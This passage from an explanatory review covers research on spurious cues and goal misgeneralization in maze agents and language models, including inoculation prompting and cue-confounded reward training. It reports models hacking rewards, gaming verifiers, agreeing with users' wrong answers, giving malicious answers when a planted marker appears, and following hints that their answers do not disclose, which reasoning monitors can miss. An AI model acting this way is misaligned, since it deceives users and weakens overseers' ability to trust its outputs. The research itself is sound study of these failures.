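|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese placed at random | Until about 10% of levels were conflict levels |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | Only below about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | Until about 10% |

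The agents still acted competently. In the two cheese tasks, they scored well at every rate on levels without a conflict, and when they missed the cheese in conflict levels, they reliably reached the corner or the dish. In the third task, they carried more keys than they could use.

The figure for the dish task depends on how the agent's input represents the dish. That input is a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. The cheese has one grid, but the researchers gave the dish six identical ones, which makes the dish more available without changing how often it coincides with the cheese. With a single grid for the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even at low conflict rates. Each extra grid made the failure more likely. Amplifying a cue has the same effect on classifiers.

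Longer training helped a little. At a conflict rate of 0.1% in the dish task, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower rates, most of the misgeneralization remained even after 1,500 million steps. The kind of conflict also mattered. In one version of the corner task, conflict levels placed the cheese only within a region around the corner, and the remaining levels placed it exactly in the corner. Agents given ordinary training scored poorly on this version, whatever the size of the region.

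### Why nearly optimal training is not enough

If training includes any conflict levels, the policy with the highest average reward pursues the intended goal in them, but real training only gets close to that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that if the conflict rate α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues only the proxy goal. If a share β of levels after training are conflict levels, this policy falls short of the best possible reward by more than β*C*.

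Suppose the best policy earns 0.9 in every level, ε is 0.01 and 1% of training levels are conflict levels. A policy that pursues the proxy goal earns 0.9 in 99% of levels and, at worst, nothing in the rest. Its average is then 0.891, which is 0.009 below the best. This gap is less than ε, so training may stop there. In this worst case, the policy earns nothing if every later level is a conflict level.

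At a conflict rate of 5%, the same policy averages 0.855 and no longer qualifies. But a policy that pursues the proxy goal in only a fifth of the conflict levels still qualifies, because it loses only 0.009 on average. Raising the conflict rate therefore rules out the complete failure before it rules out partial ones. The researchers found such partial failures when they mapped how agents performed with the cheese in each square of a maze. Some agents still failed at certain cheese positions but succeeded at others.

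The theorem shows only that failure is possible. It doesn't account for inductive bias, which determines which of the acceptable policies training ends on. The six grids for the dish made failure more likely without changing α or the reward, so the 1% and 10% in the table can't simply be estimates of ε. The effect of longer training does fit the theorem, because more training should reduce ε.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

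The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replaces average reward with *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets there. An adversary chooses the distribution of levels Λ to make regret as large as possible, and training looks for the policy π that keeps this maximum small:

min<sub>π</sub> max<sub>Λ</sub> regret(π, Λ)

In the example, the adversary would present only conflict levels, and the proxy-seeking policy would have a regret of 0.9. If a policy failed in only a fifth of the conflict levels, the adversary could concentrate on those. The researchers prove that any policy whose regret against the adversary is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on any later mixture of the same levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about a level. If it can't, some regret is unavoidable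 and the guarantee weakens.

Group DRO works on a similar principle, giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Unlike group DRO, the adversary finds difficult levels by itself, so nobody has to name the proxy goal or label the conflicts.

In practice, the adversary is a program that keeps a store of 4,096 levels. One version, prioritized level replay, samples levels from the ordinary training mixture, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored levels. To estimate regret, both need a value for the best possible reward in each level. The researchers tried calculating it exactly, which works only because these mazes are simple enough to solve, and estimating it from the highest reward the agent had obtained in that level.

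At a conflict rate of 1%, all these methods prevented the failure in the corner task, while ordinary training did not. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three tasks at every conflict rate above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But with the estimated maximum, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Agents rarely get a high reward by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate of the best possible reward was too low and the conflict levels seemed to involve little regret.

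The adversary also can't select levels that never occur. When the mixture contained no conflict levels, the methods failed unless the researchers let ACCEL create some by altering existing levels, for example by moving the cheese. The approach therefore requires a simulator that can produce conflict levels and a reward that is correct on them. It also roughly doubled the running time, because estimating regret required playing extra levels.

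Choosing levels by low reward instead of high regret does not work. The researchers tested an adversary that did this on the corner task, and for most conflict rates, about 80% of the levels in its store had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach. Agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels. Regret avoids the problem because it is zero in a level where no policy can earn anything.

### Goals left over from earlier training

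In all these experiments, the agent trained on one task throughout. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the rewarded target changes partway through training. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with one of three colours (red, blue or black) and one of four shapes (cross, plus, ring or diamond). Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, chosen from the eight red or black ones. This gave 108 agents for the main analysis.

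Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. One extra colour and two extra shapes brought the total to 24 possible objects, or 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Most pairs had no right answer. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross has no reason to prefer a blue ring to a green diamond. The experiment therefore measures what an agent pursues when its training doesn't determine the choice.

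The choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. If an agent picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, it should pick A over C at 6 to 1. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near ties. (This figure averages over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting object in the maze.)

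Agents kept goals from the first stage of training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles gradient starvation, since an agent that already heads for red objects has little left to learn from the red cross.

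#### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its list of training targets alone. They call the method *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, *w*, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

*v* = φ · *Sw*

where φ lists the object's colour and shape, and the matrix *S* describes how easily the agent learns to value each feature and how far learning about one affects another. The predicted chance that the agent reaches an object when there is no other is e<sup>v</sup>/(1 + e<sup>v</sup>). Each simulated training stage adjusts *w* to raise this chance for the current target. A second term, with strength τ, favours uncertainty and stops the target's value from rising beyond 1/τ. The next stage starts from the *w* that the last one produced.

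The fitted τ is 0.698, so training pushes the target's value towards 1.43, which the model divides between the target's colour and shape. The table applies the fitted numbers to two training histories, assuming that all values start at zero and each stage runs until the values settle.

| Training history | Final value of red | Final value of cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 |

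The second agent already assigns a value of 0.60 to a red cross when its second stage starts, because it values red. Only 0.83 remains to be learned, and part of that also goes to red. The simulation therefore reproduces both the strengthening of the shared feature and the weak learning of the new one.

Brown and Young measured the mismatch between the model's predictions and the agents' choices. Random guessing gave 0.368. Values fitted separately to each agent's observed choices gave 0.125, the lowest possible for any model that adds up the values of separate features. The proposed model reached 0.151, which is 89% of the way from guessing to that limit. A version given only the last target got 67% of the way, so the earlier target matters too. A version given both targets but not their order got 88%. The targets an agent trained on therefore explain far more of its choices than their order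 does, at least with two stages, although order had clear effects when the targets shared a feature.

The model, fitted only to one-stage agents, also predicted the choices of two-stage agents. This is a stronger test than fitting all the data at once, because the one-stage data contained no examples of a change of target.

### Colour or shape

On average, Brown and Young's agents relied on shape more than colour. An earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had the opposite result. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

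Part of the difference comes from which shapes and colours the experimenters used. In Brown and Young's results, crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Black was the weakest feature. The walls were also black, so an agent looking for a black object had to rely on its shape, which lowers the average for colour. Without black, shape's lead would be smaller, but shape would probably still lead, since crosses, pluses and rings have more influence than red or blue in the fitted model.

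How an image encodes colour can also affect which object an agent pursues. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the yellow-line maze and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents find the goal through one colour channel, and that which channel they use is arbitrary. Images store colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that looks for the line in the green channel can therefore detect a yellow gem easily, but may detect a red line only faintly or not at all. Such an agent appears to prefer colour to shape even if it never detected the red line.

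Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that retraining an agent with only the random seed changed could alter its preference. Langosco and colleagues had described the behaviour they observed as consistent across several seeds, but they may have used too few to reveal the variation. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed. This affects their case studies more than their averages over many agents, because a second run of any one agent might have produced a different preference.

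## Language models fine-tuned on ambiguous examples

Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from earlier training after their target changed. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text (pretraining) before they train on a particular task (fine-tuning), so they carry over far more from earlier training. To find out which rules a pretrained model tends to adopt, researchers fine-tune it on texts where a surface rule, such as the presence of a certain word, gives the same label as the intended rule. They then test it on conflict cases, where the two rules give different labels.

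### Pretraining and the preference for grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks of this kind by pairing four grammatical features with five surface features. In one task, the intended rule is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the cue is the word "the". These simplified sentences follow its design:

| Sentence | Main verb ends in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Use |
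|---|---|---|---|
| Cats that eat the fish are purring | Yes | Yes | Training, label 1 |
| Cats that are eating some fish purr | No | No | Training, label 0 |
| Cats that eat some fish are purring | Yes | No | Test, label 1 |
| Cats that are eating the fish purr | No | Yes | Test, label 0 |

The researchers pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also used the public RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model at conflict rates of 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%. With 10,000 training sentences, a rate of 0.1% means ten. The test sentences came from different templates, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising a template from training.

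As a control, each model first had to learn each feature on its own, with no competing feature. Most passed, including those with little pretraining, although models with less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features. The researchers left the failures out of the main results:

| Words of pretraining | Conflict rate at which grammar overtook the surface rule |
|---|---|
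| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

Models could therefore represent grammatical features long before they relied on them more than on surface features. The last row is less certain than the others because it comes from a single model, which was also trained on more kinds of text.

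The preference also depended on the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without conflict cases, but relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case. When the alternative rule was whether the sentence had an irregular past verb, the public RoBERTa needed ten conflict cases to stop relying on title case, and the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed about a hundred. When the cue was the word "the", the public model usually followed grammar without any conflict cases.

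### Predicting which feature a model will use

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict these preferences from how easily a model can extract each feature. They measured this by description length, the number of bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs and trains a model on each batch of labels as it arrives. If the model learns the feature quickly, the later labels need few bits.

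The first experiment used a small network trained on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits. Every positive training example contained both the cue and the core feature, and the conflict cases were negative examples that contained the cue without the core feature. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, which took about 300 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its 200,000 training sequences were conflict cases. When the core feature was that the first and last numbers match, which took about 398,000 bits, the network still relied on the cue even when a large share of its training sequences were conflict cases.

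The team then tested pretrained models on 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one, the core feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. For each dataset, the team found the lowest conflict rate at which the model classified almost perfectly. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer conflict cases the model needed, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for the language model T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was easier to extract than the cue, models used it even without conflict cases in the training data.

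Lovering and colleagues say they have not established that ease of extraction causes the preference. Their two measurements also overlap, because they measured the core feature in these sentences by training the whole model to separate examples with both features from examples with only the cue. Fine-tuning has to teach nearly the same distinction. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later applied the idea of extractability to training by reward.

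### Ambiguity inside the prompt

A large language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of learning in the base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and in a version trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one case, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could depend on either sentiment or subject. The researchers scored each model on 1,200 cases where the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

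Both the base model and the instruction-trained model relied much more on sentiment than on rival features such as length, punctuation or the word "food". On tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model tended to use the rival feature, while the instruction-trained model tended to use the intended one. When the rival feature was genre (government documents or fiction), the base model followed it in 87.9% of cases where the two features conflicted, compared with 28.7% for the instruction-trained model.

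Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the rival feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with words that named the feature, added an instruction to use it, or turned half of the examples into conflict cases that supported it. The table shows how often the instruction-trained model then followed the rival feature when judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| Rival feature | No hint | Label words | Instruction | Half conflict cases |
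|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre (government or fiction) | 28.7% | 95.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 34.7% | 33.8% | 63.4% | 35.4% |
| Length of the second sentence | 27.3% | 22.8% | 34.1% | 40.1% |
| Word overlap between the sentences | 39.2% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 51.9% |

Naming the genre reversed the model's preference, and worked better than eight examples that ruled out the intended task. Naming the length had no effect, and even with eight contrary examples the model followed length less than half the time. The difference probably comes from what the model learned in pretraining to treat as a topic of classification, so a feature's availability depends on its meaning as well as its form. The difference can't come from how hard the features are to compute, because a short program can measure length far more easily than genre.

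Surface form still matters in more recent models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate sentence structures with subject areas, even after many rounds of training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined why Tülu 3 often adds "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part mathematics questions. The phrase accompanied such questions in the fine-tuning data. Removing it from the data eliminated the behavior, and changing the share of examples that contained it changed how often the model used it.

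### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Since a pretrained model already has many of the relevant concepts, developers can refer to a cue or an unwanted trait in words. Inoculation prompting, a remedy from 2025, relies on this:

1. Take training examples whose answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave the answers unchanged.
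3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

Two teams, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, introduced the method at about the same time in papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). (Warstadt and colleagues had used "inoculation" for something else, the addition of conflict cases.)

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals on questions unrelated to mathematics. If the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. If the prompts instead asked for capitals, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

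In a second experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included a request for Spanish, the model always answered in French.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a planted cue. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags for the subjects it mentioned, such as food or service. They selected the reviews so that those tagged "ambiance" always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this relation. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) plants nearly the same cue in the same collection of reviews, with 4,038 training examples and 4,279 counterexamples for testing. Both experiments create the cue by selecting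 reviews, so no text has to be edited.

The inoculation instruction stated that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The best of six wordings restored most of the accuracy lost to the cue. Instructions that instead linked higher sentiment to food or shoe size worked much worse. The method also beat the alternatives when food was the cue and the reviews had no tags to make it obvious.

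### Why the request helps

The instruction has to describe either the fault in the training data or the unwanted trait. Tan and colleagues showed this with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing code with hidden security flaws, also starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A training instruction that described the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced the effect, and so did one that mentioned subtle errors in its code. A placebo worded almost the same as the second instruction, but without the mention of errors, did not greatly reduce it.

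In another experiment, researchers added a marker to the prompts of 6,000 examples of insecure code but not to those of 6,000 examples of secure code. Without an inoculation instruction during training, the marker later triggered malicious answers. An instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contains "an unusual token" prevented most of these answers, even though it didn't identify the marker. An instruction that mentioned malice but no trigger was much less effective.

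In a more direct test, they gave two neutral instructions new meanings. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of these two sentences in every prompt. "You are Bob" reduced the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals. The results partly support the idea that inoculation uses associations the model already has.

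Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. This resembles gradient starvation. If the prompt already makes Spanish words likely, they contribute little to the loss, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the capitals.

Wichers and colleagues express a similar idea as an equation. Let *B* be the level of a trait in the original model without the instruction, *P* its level in the original model with the instruction, and *D* its level in the training answers. After inoculated training, the level without the instruction is

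*A* = *B* + *k*(*D* − *P*)

where *k* is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is gone. Suppose *B* is 10 on a scale of 100, *D* is 80 and *k* is 1. Ordinary training has no instruction, so *P* equals *B* and the trait rises to 80. With an instruction that raises the trait to 70 before training, only 10 points remain to be learned and the trait ends at 20. If the instruction raised it to 90, training would push it down to 0.

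In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini across eight traits, *k* was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large changes. The equation also predicts that the instructions that bring out the unwanted trait most strongly before training will work best. The correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked was 0.90 with the ambiance cue and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings.

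### What inoculation costs

The instruction may also bring out a wanted trait, in which case the model learns less of that trait too. Wichers and colleagues tried to teach GPT-4.1 mini empathy from answers that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness during training kept the model from learning either trait, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Inoculating against brevity worked much better when the wanted trait was playfulness. In Tan and colleagues' first experiment, asking for Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn less of the wanted habit of writing in capital letters, but Qwen2.5-7B was not affected in this way, and they have no explanation for the difference.

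A model may also distinguish between traits that its developers think of as one. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on mathematics problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model agreed and praised the user. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Adding requests for praise to the training prompts made it praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes. Most instructions asserting that the user was correct reduced agreement with wrong answers, though "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

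These instructions work only if developers know the trait beforehand and the model complies. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions asking for harmful advice often failed to produce it, perhaps because the original model refused, and that some other traits were hard to bring out with any prompt. Longer training can also weaken the effect. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in two settings and suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the instruction.

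The unwanted trait can also return. The model trained on restaurant reviews relied more on ambiance than an ordinary fine-tuned model did when the prompt asked it to. It is more worrying when a trait returns without being requested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious and evil, and the model still gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts revived a behaviour most strongly when they produced internal activity similar to that in inoculated training, and this similarity predicted revival better than similar wording did. The evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that a developer can't find all the risky prompts by searching for text like the original instruction.

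These revivals show that the model still learns the trait to some extent despite inoculation, but in a way that depends on context. The equation can't capture this dependence because it compares only two contexts, with the instruction and without it.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the worded instruction with a trained label that ordinary typed text can't reproduce. This reduced leakage and deliberate triggering on examples of cheating at tasks. But on the mathematics problems with agreeable answers, its models agreed with wrong answers more often than models with worded instructions did.

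### Adding a few clean examples

Plain inoculation puts the instruction in every training prompt, so the training data has no examples of how to answer without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, assumed that developers could find a small set of answers with the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. These answers made up 5% of the data. The researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training, paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and inoculated the rest of the data.

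They compared this with plain inoculation in six set-ups, using models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In one, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. In another, the models were meant to learn technical vocabulary from harmful financial advice. The unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts in every set-up, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Repeating the same clean examples equally often also improved plain inoculation, but by less, so changing the prompts also helped.

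The repeated 5% worked about as well as 25% or 50% clean examples without repetition. In Sagawa and colleagues' image networks, by contrast, giving more weight to rare cases did little for models large enough to memorise them. One possible reason is that the language models could already distinguish French from capital letters, so the clean examples only had to indicate which trait to keep.

When answers with the unwanted trait were mistakenly included in the clean set, the trait appeared much more often under ordinary prompts. Mistakenly inoculating clean answers had little effect on how often the trait appeared under those prompts, and made it less common under the inoculation instruction, roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers. Inoculating an answer is therefore the safer choice when developers are unsure about it.

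Variety seems to help only for the clean examples. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) drew the inoculation instruction at random from a set of wordings and found that smaller sets protected better.

### Removing a concept from the model's activity

Developers can also act on an unwanted concept inside the model, without describing it in a prompt. In concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025), they find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the concept and remove that direction during fine-tuning. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object that the method requires someone to identify the concept, and that removing it can hurt performance on the task if the model has a legitimate use for it.

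Emergent misalignment can be treated as a case of a spurious cue. All the insecure code in the original training set came from prompts that asked for hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer. Because this malicious character was present in every example, fine-tuning couldn't separate it from the task. When the prompts gave an educational purpose for the same code, the broad misalignment did not appear. The cue here is a kind of author, a concept that a network without pretraining would lack.

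One method fine-tunes the model twice. The first run provides the strongest single direction in the change to each layer's weights. The second run starts again from the original model and subtracts the part of every update that lies along this direction. The model keeps what it already knew along that direction but can't learn to rely on it more. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance gained on the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment fell about fivefold.

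Developers don't have to identify the cue, but the method depends on the cue producing the strongest shared change in the weights. The supporting proof assumes that the cue pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, and much harder than the task does. A malicious character may meet this condition because earlier safety training had made such a character unlikely. If a cue changes the weights less than the task does, the strongest shared change may come from the task, and the method would then suppress the skill the developers wanted.

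## Language models rewarded while a cue gives the answer away

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, whereas in fine-tuning it learns from answers that someone else wrote. For mathematics, a short program can assign the reward by comparing only the final answer with the known solution, so a model that follows a cue to the right answer gets the same reward as one that solves the problem.

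### A correct reward that fits two rules

A confounded reward gives the right score on every training case, unlike a reward with a bug. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes the buggy kind, in which models exploit weaknesses in the checking program instead of working out the rule they were asked to find.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, built two faults into training on mathematics problems. In one version, the checker accepted any answer divisible by 5, as well as the right answer. An auditor could find this fault by reading the rewarded answers, because some would be wrong. In the other, the checker was accurate, but each question's index number was also its answer. Every rewarded answer was right, so only a comparison across questions could reveal the problem. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with these index numbers earned more reward than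 one trained on clean data, but it failed when the researchers removed the number or made it misleading.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization, a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward of the answer − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

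Training makes every word in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes eight answers, and the two right ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If the model solved the problem in one right answer and followed a cue in the other, both still have an advantage of 1.73.

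If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero, and *DAPO* (2025) points out that the question then contributes nothing to training. A model that can already solve its training questions therefore gains little from using a cue.

### When the right option is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used the position of the right answer as the cue. They turned school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset into multiple-choice questions with four options. A language model wrote the three wrong options to reflect common mistakes. In the biased training set of 1,266 questions, the right answer was always option A. A control set had the same questions with the options shuffled.

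The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using three random seeds. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in a random position.

Many of the smaller models chose A more than 90% of the time after biased training. So did Llama 3.1 8B, whose share of A answers rose from 26% to 94% while its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, compared with 67% after training on shuffled options. With only 135 questions, these scores have a margin of error of up to about 8 points. That is too small to explain falls of 40 or 50 points, but it could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

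Llama 3.1 8B chose a letter other than A 6% of the time, and it was almost always right when it did. A model that always chose A would score about 25%, so one that chose another letter 6% of the time could score at most about 31%, which is what Llama 3.1 8B scored.

The larger Qwen models kept high accuracy and showed little preference for A, although they had the same reward. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B is larger than the 7B Qwen model.

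The order of training may have mattered. Mishra and colleagues first trained the models to give only a letter, then to give the answer followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before answering. In the first two stages, a model that could solve a problem only by writing out the steps would have gained a lot from choosing A, because it had to answer before writing any steps. This could explain why a model capable of scoring 82% still learned the shortcut, but the study did not compare different training orders.

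### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Some models worked out the right answer and then chose option A anyway. One test question asks how much more juice box C costs than box B, when box A costs $4, B costs $5 more than A, and C costs $7 more than A. The biased version of Qwen2.5 3B calculated that B costs $9, C costs $11, and the difference is $2, which was option D. It then chose option A, which was $3.

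Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They measured it in two ways: they compared the last number in the reasoning with the right answer, and they had the language model GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the reasoning supported the right solution. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the reasoning was right but the chosen letter was wrong.

| Model | Judge, shuffled training | Judge, always A | Number check, shuffled training | Number check, always A |
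|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 21.7 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 42.7 | 0.2 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.0 | 10.1 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.1 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 29.1 | 0.5 | 15.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1 | 26.9 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.4 | 8.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

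The gap is largest for models in the middle of the range. The weakest models often can't solve the problem, so they have no correct reasoning for their answer to contradict, and the larger Qwen models mostly choose the correct letter. For Qwen2.5 3B, the judge's figure of 66% is close to the maximum, since a model that always chooses A is wrong on only about 75% of the questions.

The two checks give different sizes for the gap. The number check is stricter and can miss correct reasoning that ends with a different number. The judge gives a gap of 31% for the smallest Gemma model even after shuffled training. The increase in the gap from one kind of training to the other is therefore better evidence than its size, and both checks show a clear increase for Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

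Decoupling between the model's reasoning and its chosen answer explains only part of the lost accuracy. After biased training, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right letter on 31% of questions, and on another 29% it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong letter. Its reasoning was thus correct on at most 60% of questions, whereas before the training it had answered 82% correctly. Biased training must also have made the written reasoning worse, or taught the model to argue for option A.

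The early stages put the answer before the reasoning, which may have taught the models to choose a letter without using their reasoning. The control models went through the same stages and mostly had small gaps, so the stages can't be the only cause.

A smaller mismatch between reasoning and answer also appears without a planted cue. In *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about images and videos and rewarded it for right answers. The share of responses whose answer matched the reasoning fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on a set of illustrated mathematics problems, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on a set of video questions.

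Their remedy is to keep the model's reasoning, shuffle the options and ask for the answer again. The model gets the full bonus only if both answers are correct. This raised the two figures to 87.5% and 82.8%. The same check should also discourage a preference for option A, because a model that always chose A would usually be wrong after the shuffle.

The opposite mismatch can also occur, where a model gives a right answer that its reasoning doesn't support. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) rewarded a model for right answers to questions about images, and its accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. The share of answers that were both right and consistent with the reasoning barely changed, from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from right answers that the written reasoning did not justify.

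A monitor that reads the reasoning may miss a shortcut because the text can look sensible. Zhang and colleagues instead interrupted the reasoning after each step and measured how far the model had settled on an answer. Models that relied on the revealing index number tended to settle early. The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the number and wrong without it. Their measure, which does not use the right answer, ranked a random shortcut response above a random non-shortcut response 87% of the time. Its F1 score was 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for a language model that read the reasoning.

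A model's visible answer may reveal even less than its reasoning does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 models questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, it mentioned the hint in its private reasoning but not in its answer. The reverse happened in 0.5%. These figures come from a search for keywords such as "professor", so they measure whether a model mentioned the hint, not whether it reasoned its way to the right answer.

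### Transfer to other questions, and attempts at repair

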